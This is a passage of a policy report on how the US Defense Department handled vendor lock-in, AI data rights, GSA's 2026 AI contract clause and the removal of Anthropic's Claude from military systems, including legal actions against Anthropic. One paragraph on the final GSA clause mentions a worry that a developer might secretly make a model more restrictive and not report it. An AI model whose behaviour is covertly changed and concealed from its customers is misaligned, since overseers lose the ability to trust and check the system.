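GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. It reports on its website whether agencies have made them. The table gives the latest status listed there, which is from July 2026 for the 2026 report and from April 2026 for the others.

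| Report | What GAO recommended | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO on AI purchasing guidance, June 2023 | Guidance for the whole Department, then for the Army, Navy and Air Force (4 recommendations) | All open |
| GAO on the Department's software licences, September 2023 | Guidance and plans for finding, analysing and reducing the effects of restrictive licences (1) | Open |
| GAO on data fees, September 2023 | A plan and timetable for tracking the fees (1) | Carried out |
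| GAO on civilian cloud licences, November 2024 | Guidance on restrictive licences and a named office to handle them at each of six agencies (12) | All open |
| GAO on AI acquisitions, April 2026 | Rules requiring four agencies to collect and share lessons from AI purchases (4) | All open |

An agency may have acted on a recommendation that GAO still lists as "open," because GAO's notes can be out of date. By April 2026, its notes on the AI purchasing guidance were about two years old, and its entries for the civilian agencies still listed letters due in May 2025 as pending. The Justice Department's position is clearer, because it rejected both recommendations GAO made to it, arguing that GAO had measured it against industry practice rather than federal policy.

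The Department agreed with every recommendation addressed to it in these five reports, then missed its own deadlines. It planned to publish AI purchasing guidance by September 2024, two months before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. It postponed the guidance on software licences from the end of September 2024 to the end of June 2026.

GAO seems to have grown impatient. Its newest report on the Department's AI, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* and published on October 14, 2026, recommended that Congress consider directing the Department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

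New guidance might not have changed much, because staff were not using the guidance the Department already had. Its Enterprise Software Initiative, which negotiates licences for the whole Department, offers template terms that let the Department run a program on any company's cloud and move it without charge. By May 2023, about 90 percent of the initiative's agreements for software on the Department's own servers included terms allowing cloud use. Yet officials on all six projects told GAO they did not know of any guidance on restrictive licences.

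### How far the findings apply to AI models

Hosting creates a similar problem. A developer decides which cloud companies may offer its model, and classified work narrows the choice further. An agency that changes clouds may therefore have to change models too, and vice versa. The company that refused to buy AI tied to one cloud was trying to avoid this.

Like custom configuration, the software that an integrator builds around a model can lock in the customer. Palantir built such software around Claude. This kind of lock-in, which GAO's officials had described before the dispute, can occur without a restrictive clause from the developer. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear in late October whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

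Bundling also carries over to AI, in a slightly different form. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. An agency can come to depend on a model this way without comparing it with others or reading its developer's terms.

Conversion charges apply less directly to AI models, because an agency that pays by subscription or usage has no permanent licence to convert. The Department of Transportation raised a similar objection to the 2024 audit, arguing that cloud services with built-in software are not comparable to separately purchased licences. GAO replied that restrictive terms can limit an agency's choices as well as raise its costs. Both points apply to AI models. An agency would probably not have to buy the same model twice, but it would still have to pay to test each new one.

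Incompatible formats probably matter less for language models than for older software. Prompts and documents are mostly ordinary text, which another model can read, though it may respond differently. Adjustments made by further training a particular model are harder to move. According to GAO, the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to encourage bidders to offer "data and model portability" and to include contract terms on vendor lock-in. Such terms help with files and licences but cannot make two models behave alike.

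AI also changes faster than most of the software GAO studied. An agency may keep the same database for ten years, but it will want a new model within months. If its tools work with more than one supplier, it can compare suppliers each time it replaces a model. If they don't, each upgrade from the same developer adds to the work the agency would lose by switching later.

Usage limits differ from every practice on GAO's list. A vendor that charges customers for using a rival's cloud wants to keep them or earn more from them, and they can usually solve the problem by paying. Anthropic was not offering to sell exceptions to its two limits. The limits also gave the Department a reason to replace Claude without making it harder to do so.

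The Department had a tool that might have drawn attention to Claude's usage limits early. The Enterprise Software Initiative's risk assessment for licences includes a worksheet on "permitted uses", which a buyer is supposed to review before negotiating. A buyer who filled it in for Claude in 2024 could have asked whether the Department was willing to depend on a model with those limits. But Claude came as part of a contractor's product, so there may have been no government buyer with a reason to fill in the worksheet.

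## Who owns what: data rights and AI licences

A buyer who filled in that worksheet for Claude would have had to read the model's licence, because the Department did not own Claude. The Department rarely owns the designs and software behind what it buys. It gets a vehicle, or a copy of a program, with a licence to use, change and share the information behind it. Defence officials call this licence data rights. For weapons, the breadth of the licence depends mostly on who paid for the development. For commercial software, it depends on the seller's standard terms, so a developer's usage policy can become part of a military contract.

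### How funding decides the rights

Suppose the Army needs spare gearboxes for a vehicle and wants to give the drawings to a second manufacturer. If the Army paid for the whole design, it can share them because it has unlimited rights to the data. The Department's purchasing rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), defines these in *Rights in Technical Data* (2023) as rights to use the data "in any manner, and for any purpose whatsoever" and to let others do so.

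If the gearbox company developed the design with its own money, the Army normally gets limited rights. It can study the drawings and share them within the government. But it needs the company's written permission to manufacture from them or, with some exceptions, to show them to outsiders, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2002). For software, the equivalent category is restricted rights.

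If the Army and the original manufacturer shared the cost, the Army gets government purpose rights. Outsiders may then use the data only "for United States government purposes", according to the definition quoted by SmallGovCon, a law firm's blog on federal contracting. The second manufacturer could use the drawings to make gearboxes for the Army but not to supply trucking companies. The Army's rights become unlimited after five years by default. Some commenters on the rule thought this was too short, and the Department replied in the Federal Register in 1995 that the parties could negotiate a longer period.

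Officials are supposed to apply the funding test to the smallest practical component, so one vehicle can contain parts in all three categories. The test has exceptions. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the Department gets unlimited rights to data on a part's form, fit and function, whoever paid. It also gets unlimited rights to data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except "detailed manufacturing or process data", which Congress excluded. Mechanics often need that kind of detail for repairs, so programs and contractors argue about what the exclusion covers.

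The two sides can also write their own terms in a specifically negotiated licence, but the Department may not accept less than limited rights in technical data. When the Navy bought its last F/A-18 fighters, it negotiated a licence that sorted the technical data into three groups. The Navy can share the first group freely. For the second, the manufacturer has the first right to do any work involving a new part or a critical safety item, and the Navy can send the data elsewhere if the manufacturer declines. The third is a set of 20 specifications that a few officials can ask to see.

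### What missing rights have cost

For the 2025 report, GAO chose five programs with known data-rights problems: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. Unsurprisingly, all five depended on single suppliers for some of their maintenance.

In a Department survey of more than 200 programs, half of those that responded had gaps in data or rights that hindered competitive buying or repairs by the government's own staff. Nearly half said the price proposed for the missing material was not fair and reasonable, and most had been unable to resolve the problem.

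The Army tried for years to get unlimited rights to the basic Stryker vehicle and failed. In 2024 it gave the manufacturer, without competition, a five-year technical support contract costing about $534 million. The Army would have paid for some support anyway, so this figure overstates the cost of the missing rights. But when it added a new gun to the Stryker, the Army told bidders it would favour those who offered broader rights, and it got a complete set of technical data for the gun and its integration with the vehicle.

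F-35 maintainers lack the technical data to repair serious corrosion without contractors, and there are too few contractors to meet the need. Program staff must use the contractor's computer systems to see current data. GAO recommended in 2014 that the program write an intellectual property strategy, and the program released one in July 2025. It is now buying the missing data bit by bit.

Even when the government has unlimited rights to a contractor's data, it holds only a licence. The contractor still owns the data and can enforce its rights against everyone else. In a dispute over the F-15 fighter, the Air Force had unlimited rights to certain data, and Boeing marked the documents with a notice telling outsiders that they could use them only with written permission from Boeing or the government. The Air Force rejected the markings. In *Boeing v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020), the Court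 of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the regulation on markings barred only unapproved markings that restrict the government's rights, and sent the case back to decide whether Boeing's notice did so.

Boeing also makes the F/A-18. Officials from that program told GAO that they had rejected 80 percent of data deliveries because of improper markings, and that contract language based on the F-15 ruling had made deliveries simpler.

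Both chambers of Congress included right-to-repair measures in their defence bills for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators removed them from the final act. A House committee backed another attempt in 2026. GAO made a narrower request, that Congress clarify how the Department and contractors should treat manufacturing data needed for maintenance.

Some programs may not know which data rights they need. According to MeriTalk, the DoD inspector general's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) found that one program office had defined and documented its requirements, but three others could not show how they had validated theirs.

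Officials who advise the Department on intellectual property told GAO that a program has the most leverage early in the acquisition process. The acquisition of the Stryker's gun supports this claim, as does the failure to get rights to the vehicle itself.

### Why commercial software comes on the seller's terms

The funding test does not apply to software that a company already sells commercially. DFARS 227.7202-1 normally requires the Department to buy it under the licence "customarily provided to the public". Under DFARS 227.7202-3, the government then has "only the rights specified in the license".

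A developer's usage policy can bind the Department even when the Department gets the model through an integrator. The developer makes the policy a condition of the integrator's licence. The integrator cannot pass on rights it never received, so the Department's licence includes the developer's limits.

The rule also lets the Department reject a standard licence that is inconsistent with federal procurement law or does not "satisfy user needs", and a licence that rules out lawful military operations arguably fails to meet a military user's needs. But if the government wants rights beyond the standard licence, it must negotiate with the contractor to see whether there are acceptable terms for transferring them. Hegseth was therefore entitled to ask for "all lawful uses", but the rule does not let the Department take rights that Anthropic refuses to grant, which may be one reason why he also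 threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

The rule fits Claude imperfectly because it covers "commercial computer software" and does not mention AI models or usage policies. Anthropic made Claude Gov for national security users and gave them different terms from the public's, so the Department could have argued that it was not a commercial product under a customary public licence. Anthropic could have replied that Claude Gov was a modest variation on a product it sold to everyone. If the Department's argument had succeeded, the rules for non-commercial software might have applied. The restricted rights under those rules mainly control how the government copies and shares a program, and do much less to limit what it uses the program for.

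The standard data-rights clauses do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, such as the $200 million prototype agreement of July 2025, so Anthropic and the Department had to agree on data rights between themselves.

### The government's newer rules for AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI, to define who owns what in AI contracts and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. The memorandum does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, a category that includes classified networks and systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. It therefore did not govern the work for which the military relied on Claude.

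The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to go much further in a draft contract clause released in March 2026, soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. A supplier that discovered a use it objected to could not have withdrawn the licence before the contract ended.

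The draft also stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. A supplier could have complied by removing a separate filter or an instruction to decline certain requests. But where the model had learned in training to refuse, GSA prohibited the refusal without requiring the retraining that would most directly correct it.

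The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, and the law firm Baker Botts concluded that it overrode vendors' safety policies. The firm also pointed out a problem for small sellers. A company with 200 employees might sell document analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs and run it on a model from a large developer, whose standard online terms it cannot change. The company would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with every provision. If the developer's policy forbade some lawful use, the company would have promised the government a right it did not have. The government could then have pursued the company, but the developer would not have been a party to the contract.

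A provision near the end of the draft allowed an agency and its contractor to agree, when the agency placed an order, to revise the paragraph containing the licence. A supplier could therefore have asked again for a usage limit with each order, and a willing agency could have granted it.

GSA withdrew the broad licence in June, after strong objections from industry. Under the new draft, the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractor would keep the base model and would not have to disclose its weights. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. GSA retreated from unrestricted use in this draft, published on June 17, less than two weeks after Trump demanded it by ordering an end to contracts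 with AI companies that want usage limits.

The clause took effect on October 19. GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets it change its own purchasing rules before a formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

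Will describes many changes from the June draft but does not mention a return of the "any lawful" licence. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the final clause does take precedence over conflicting terms of service. How much this weakens a usage policy would depend on the contract. A ban on autonomous weapons would not conflict with an order for a chatbot that answers questions about pensions, but a ban on mass surveillance might conflict with an order for software that analyses location records.

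The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report material changes that increase bias, loosen a model's guardrails or worsen its performance. The Department's lawyers had worried that Anthropic might secretly train a model to be more restrictive. A contractor would have to report that change only if it counted as worse performance, and a developer trying to hide it presumably wouldn't report it anyway.

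### What the customer keeps when the supplier changes

The Department's contracts for Claude's classified work are not public, and GSA's March draft clause did not govern them. The draft is still useful because it assigns the rights to an AI system almost part by part. The table combines its approach with the usual terms of commercial licences.

| Item | Who usually holds the rights | Does it survive a change of supplier? |
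|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | The developer | No, the licence ends |
| Fine-tuned weights | Depends on the contract; the government under the March draft | Rarely in usable form |
| Prompts | The government | Yes, but staff have to retest them |
| Agent workflows | Whoever built them, unless the contract transfers them | Yes, if the government owns them or the integrator stays |
| Test sets | Whoever wrote them; the government for its own tests | Yes |
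| Usage logs | The government, except for some technical data | Yes, if it exports them in time |
| Outputs | The government, except for other people's material in them | Yes |

The weights are the only item that a departing customer needs but cannot take. A developer pays for the base model with its own money and licenses it to many customers, so the government gets a narrow right to use it under either the funding test or the commercial rule. Keeping a copy on a classified server doesn't expand that right. The files may still run after the licence expires, but the Department no longer has the right to run them.

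Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from a particular kind of work, complicates ownership. Under the March draft, the government would have owned any customised model that a contractor produced for it, while the developer kept the base model. If the fine-tuning changed the weights throughout, the same file would contain both sides' property, and the government could not use its part without a licence to the rest. Some methods store the changes in a small separate file, which the government could keep. But that file works only with the model it was made for, so an agency that left the developer would own something it could not use. It could still use the training examples to fine-tune a replacement model.

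GSA's March draft gave the government ownership of its prompts. An agent workflow, the sequence of steps a model follows to complete a longer task, also belonged to the government if the contractor developed it specifically for the government under the contract. The draft excluded anything the contractor had already built or had developed independently, so an integrator's general-purpose tools would remain the integrator's. This makes little legal difference when an agency replaces the model but keeps the integrator. If the agency wants to replace the integrator too, it may have to rebuild the workflows.

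Test sets are probably the most valuable thing for an agency to own before it changes supplier. An agency with a good set of realistic tasks and checked answers can test a rival model on them in advance, which lowered the switching cost in the worked example. Under GSA's draft, the government would own all benchmarks, test data and methods it developed or used for its assessments, and could withhold them from the contractor. Withholding them helps because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them. The Department and the cloud companies tested Claude without Anthropic, so the Department need not have lost its tests when Anthropic left.

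Logs record what users asked and what the system did. The March draft gave them to the government, but excluded technical measurements such as token counts (the amount of text a model processes) and processing times, provided they contained no government data or "government usage context". The final clause defines that phrase to cover records that reveal how the government works or would let someone infer its non-public activities. Records showing a sudden rise in night-time use at one command could meet this definition even if nobody can see the prompts.

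Owning logs is of little use to a customer that cannot export them. GSA's March draft required tools to export the government's data in open formats, in enough detail to reconstruct it in another system. The contractor had to delete its own copies when the contract ended. An agency that ordered deletion before checking its export could lose the record of how its staff had used the old model.

The government also owns the reports, summaries and code that a model produces for it. According to Wiley, the final clause excludes background data and third parties' proprietary material, so an agency does not acquire a commercial database by having a chatbot quote from it. Developers' commercial terms commonly forbid customers to use outputs to train a competing model. An agency changing suppliers might want to train the new model on the old one's best answers. It can do so if its contract gives it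 the outputs without such conditions, but if it accepted the standard licence, it may need the old supplier's permission.

A customer with few data rights is less locked in with AI than with weapons. The Army may keep a vehicle for decades, and only the company with the drawings can make certain parts for it. But an agency does not need the right to repair an old AI model if it can license a better one.

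## What it took to remove Claude from military systems

An agency that licenses a better model still has to get it working in every system that used the old one. The Department had to do this while US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, and it took about seven months. The removal is the best direct evidence of how difficult and expensive it is for a military to change AI suppliers. But the Department has not published the cost, and most of the people who described the work had a reason to make it sound easy or hard.

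### How the deadline moved

On February 27, 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out, which would have ended on August 27. On March 6, the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. The order also covered other companies' work on defence contracts, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

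Davies issued a second order on April 2 that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The wording was almost identical, but she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had temporarily blocked one of the two designations but left the Department free to change suppliers by lawful means. That ruling probably explains the new wording, and perhaps the new date.

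The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on May 21. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on July 9, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. The laboratory asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove them all by September 1, which left four weeks for paperwork before the 180 days ended. Some contractors had heard about the order earlier.

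Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work that had no viable alternative. She also told officials to remove Claude first from the systems that support the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). That sequence makes sense if Claude is dangerous, but if the main worry is disruption, it is safer to practise on less important systems first.

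On September 10 Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, put the delay at about two months and attributed it to the large number of systems that contained Claude. The dates suggest a shorter delay. October 5 is less than six weeks after the August deadline and six days after the September one, and the last use of Claude may have come before the announcement.

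### What has to change besides the model

Most of the work of replacing a model comes from what people have connected to it and learned about it. Turning a model off is quick. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and Treasury staff had lost access about a week later. Installing a different model is also quick, as a source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March.

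Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software in a few controlled places and could not fire a weapon. A source told CBS News that its main task was to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and relevant details. Replacing it was therefore probably easier than replacing software that flies an aircraft.

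Even a simple workflow takes some rebuilding when its model is replaced. Suppose a workflow collects the night's intelligence reports, has Claude list every place and time they mention, and maps the results. A new model may write the coordinates in another format, or leave out a place that Claude would have included with a warning. A developer then has to rewrite the prompt, adjust the connection to the map, and check the results against reports whose contents are already known.

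Maven contained many such pieces. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said developers had built some of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One of the two sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform. Ordinary code that Claude wrote will run without Claude, but an agent that calls Claude at each step will not. Developers were frustrated that they might lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

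A Pentagon technologist said some staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows. This was convenient for them, but it meant more workflows to move off Claude later.

The new model also needs security approval. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Yet the whole removal took about half as long as Saunders estimated. His estimate may have been for complete systems, whereas Palantir could keep its approved platform and change only the model inside it. The Department may also have prioritized these approvals.

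On March 17, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Testing had already started by then. In early March, the Department asked 25 "power users", people who already relied heavily on its AI tools, to compare models from OpenAI, Google and others. They worked in five regional commands around the world and used a platform separate from Maven. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (The Star, 2026) reports a senior official's description of the early results. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and adapting the prompts to each model helped improve its results.

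An agency that tests a rival model with prompts its staff wrote for Claude will tend to underrate the rival and overestimate what it would lose by switching. Rewriting the prompts first makes the comparison fairer, but requires the agency to do part of the work of switching before deciding whether to switch.

### Whether users would follow

Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that this risk would rise slightly during the switch, because people would check for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Users who had customised Claude the most would be the most exposed.

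In March, many users did not want to switch from Claude. One contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model available and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Career technology staff resented the order because they had only just persuaded military operators to use AI. One official said that staff had gone back to doing some tasks, including searching large datasets, by hand in programs such as Excel.

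Resistance seems to have faded. The senior official told The Star that by late May power users had objected less than the Department expected, although some had assumed they would prefer Claude. In September, Michael told Vincent that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both.

Michael and the senior official both spoke for the side that had ordered the change, and the official released no scores or rankings. Twenty-five enthusiasts are also a poor sample of a department with about three million staff. They may learn a new model more easily than most people, though they also had the most to lose from the change. Still, the March complaints and the September praise can both be accurate, because by September the rival models had improved and users had practised with them.

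### The contractors' share

Much of the work fell on companies that sell to the Department. Four technology trade associations described that work to the appeals court in April, in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Their members had put Claude into products and used it to write code, test software for security flaws and automate office work. As the associations understood the rules, a contractor had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?"

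For example, a company might sell the Army a program for scheduling truck repairs that does not contain Claude, though one engineer used Claude to write some of the code and another used it to look for bugs. The company would have to find both uses and work out whether either broke the rules. It might then have to replace Claude, test the program again and certify in writing that it had complied, separately for each contract.

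The associations said that companies often cannot tell which lines of code Claude helped to write, and cannot cleanly remove them. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, gave Alper the related example of open-source code that originated with Anthropic. Breaking Defense pointed out that a company may also use a subcontractor's software without knowing what that software relies on.

Contractors sometimes had less time than the Department gave itself. According to TechNet, contracting officers wanted companies to begin complying within days or weeks rather than 180 days. Some TechNet members had found no workable substitute for certain uses of Claude. In some cases, they expected to need at least six months of development and training to match the security of what they already had.

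The associations were supporting Anthropic in court and represent the companies that would pay, so they had an incentive to stress the burden. They did not say how many members faced a six-month rebuild or what it would cost. The six-month figure was also a forecast, made less than two months into the phase-out. The length of the whole removal makes six months plausible for the harder cases. Other companies did switch, including an Anthropic partner that moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

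Legal uncertainty made the work harder to plan. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another model or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. Waiting could save the cost of a rebuild, but the work would be rushed if there was no settlement. The appeals court did not uphold the remaining designation until September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, four days before the Department's deadline.

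### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael and Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who both had direct knowledge of the change, described it as smooth, but others described it differently. Sankar discussed it on television in October, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

| Who | When | Account | Reason for caution |
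|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | March | Replacing Claude is slow and wasteful, and some work is now manual | Many preferred Claude, and some expected it to return |
| Michael | September 10 | All the Maven and Palantir work moved "months ago" | He had led the talks with Anthropic and defended the break |
| The BBC's sources, reportedly | Late September | Claude was still in Maven | Their positions and motives are unknown |
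| Sankar | October 11 | The Department has replaced Claude, with no operational impact | Palantir sells the ability to switch models |

Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if they meant different parts of Maven, which has many users and workflows. The Marine Corps had decided by March 20, when Colonel Arlon Smith told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Yet in late May The Star described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran. Palantir may have moved its standard tools in early summer and left some custom workflows on Claude until September. Michael may also have exaggerated.

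His figure of 90 percent has a similar problem, because he did not say what he was counting. If a command moves the easiest 90 of its 100 workflows, it has moved 90 percent of them, but the other ten may take more work than those 90 combined. The percentage would also be different if he was counting users or prompts.

Sankar's claim of no operational impact is hard to reconcile with staff searching datasets by hand, unless he meant only that no operation failed. An analyst who needs an afternoon for a job that used to take 20 minutes has lost time, even if the operation goes ahead.

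Sankar also said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If those figures are right, everyone would have noticed losing AI for even a few days. The Department avoided such a gap by continuing to use Claude, which Anthropic could not switch off, while it prepared the replacements. The removal is therefore much better evidence about a planned exit than about a sudden one.

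The result is discouraging for a supplier hoping to hold a usage limit. The Department depended on Claude during a war, yet stopped using it within the year. It may have needed less than the seven months it took, since it extended its own deadline and some staff stalled. But the speed is weak evidence that the change was easy, because a government can finish a difficult change quickly by spending more or by accepting worse tools for a while.

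### What a proper measurement would need

An auditor would first need a list, made before removal began, of every system and workflow that used Claude in February. The auditor could then count how many workflows staff moved to other tools, how many they abandoned, and how many they continued under an exemption. Abandoning a workflow helps the Department meet its deadline, but it is a loss if people still needed that workflow.

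The auditor would also need figures for staff hours, contractors' bills and security approvals. The Department tests every new version of Claude before using it, so some of that spending would have happened anyway. The switching cost includes only the spending beyond that.

Performance is harder to compare. The Department would have to give the old and new models the same realistic tasks, with prompts suited to each, and record the time and errors. Users' impressions can mislead because they also reflect the software around the model. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but the official blamed the Department's GenAI.mil portal, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the model to their email.

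Different commands probably changed models at different times, so an auditor could compare a command that had just switched with a similar one still using Claude. Comparing them over the same weeks would help because a busy month in the war would affect both.

The comparison also has to allow for progress in AI. Suppose a unit writes 100 intelligence summaries a week with Claude. After it changes suppliers, output falls to 70 for eight weeks, then rises to 110 with the new model. The unit has lost 240 summaries and needs another 24 weeks to make them up. But if a newer version of Claude would also have raised output to 110, changing suppliers produced no gain to offset the loss.

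## What the government can do to a supplier that refuses

Removing Claude burdened the Department, and the government also tried to penalize Anthropic. Its responses to a supplier that refuses its terms can range from letting a contract lapse to telling other companies to shun the supplier, and the harsher ones take away more of the supplier's business.

| Response | What it reaches | Used against Anthropic? |
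|---|---|---|
| Not renewing a contract | Future sales to the agency | Open to the Department throughout |
| Terminating a contract | Work already agreed | Accounts conflict |
| Defense Production Act | The supplier's freedom to decline an order | Threatened on February 24, never used |
| Section 3252 designation | The Department's national security systems, including subcontractors' parts | Yes; ruled unlawful on August 27 |
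| FASCSA designation | The Department's contracts and subcontracts for information technology | Yes; upheld on September 25 |
| Order of February 27 to military contractors | All their business with the supplier | Yes; ruled unlawful on August 27 |

### Ending the contract

The Department needs almost no reason to let a contract lapse. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court recognised that the government can choose its suppliers much as a private buyer can.

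The government can also cancel work that the two sides have already agreed on. Under an ordinary federal contract, it can do this for its own convenience if it pays for the work done so far. Anthropic's prototype agreement of July 2025 fell outside those rules, so the consequences of cancelling it depended on the agreement's own terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

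Officials generally may not end a company's contract to punish it for speaking on a public issue, although courts weigh the company's rights against the government's needs as a customer. According to Judge Lin's order, a government lawyer was asked whether the government could terminate a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin wrote that the First Amendment had already settled the question.

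To shut a company out of federal work, agencies normally suspend or debar it under rules that give it notice and a chance to respond. Other contractors then can't give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless the subcontract is for an off-the-shelf commercial product or there is a compelling reason. The government did not take this route with Anthropic. *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the Department had used a rarely invoked statute rather than ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

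### Forcing the company to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. Hegseth's February 24 threat to use the Act was more unusual, because the Department already had Claude and wanted to remove two conditions on its use.

The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders under the Defense Production Act generally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued both. Its terms for the Pentagon had included the two limits from the beginning, and it had never supplied Claude for military use without them. The Pentagon could have answered that removing two contract clauses does not make Claude a different product, or relied on the president's broader power under the act to allocate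 materials and services. No court had to rule on these arguments because Hegseth never invoked the act.

Compulsion would have worked better for the copies of Claude already on classified servers than for later versions. The limits on the existing copies were only contractual, so the Department mainly needed permission. Engineers have to train a new version, and a government cannot easily make unwilling engineers do good work.

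Like Amodei, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought the threat was inconsistent with a designation. A customer can need a product and distrust its maker, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But if the Department really feared sabotage, it had little reason to consider forcing the company to keep supplying it.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

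A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the Department exclude a supplier's products from its systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws.

Congress passed the older law, now section 3252, in 2010, when it worried that a global technology industry had left the Department open to attacks on its networks. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may subvert a national security system, for example by sabotaging it or secretly adding a harmful function.

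Under section 3252, the Department can keep a supplier out of those systems and out of components that contractors buy for them. It cannot make other agencies drop the supplier, and the rules do not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. Section 3252 could bar a company from building Claude into an Army targeting system, but not from using Claude to plan an office move.

The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which measures he considered. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence.

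The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, is broader. It lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function.

A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply before an agency acts under FASCSA. The agency can delay both if it finds an urgent national security need, as Hegseth did. The supplier then has 60 days to challenge the action in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. No other court can review it.

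### The order to military contractors

Hegseth's announcement of February 27 went much further than either law. He wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon from hosting Claude for anyone, because Amazon also sold cloud services to the military. It would also have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that also sold to the military from using Claude to answer questions from airlines.

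The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order and asked Lin to assume Hegseth could not have meant it. She refused, because the order was explicit and the Department could enforce it quietly by not awarding contracts to companies that ignored it. Hegseth had not withdrawn the order, and at an earlier hearing the government's lawyer had declined to accept an injunction against it and said the Department would "take action as needed".

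An order can do damage even if it has no legal basis. This one stood for 27 days, until Lin blocked it on March 26. Meanwhile, several law firms told clients they might want to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. A contractor whose income depends on the Department has little reason to test whether the secretary will enforce such an order while it stands.

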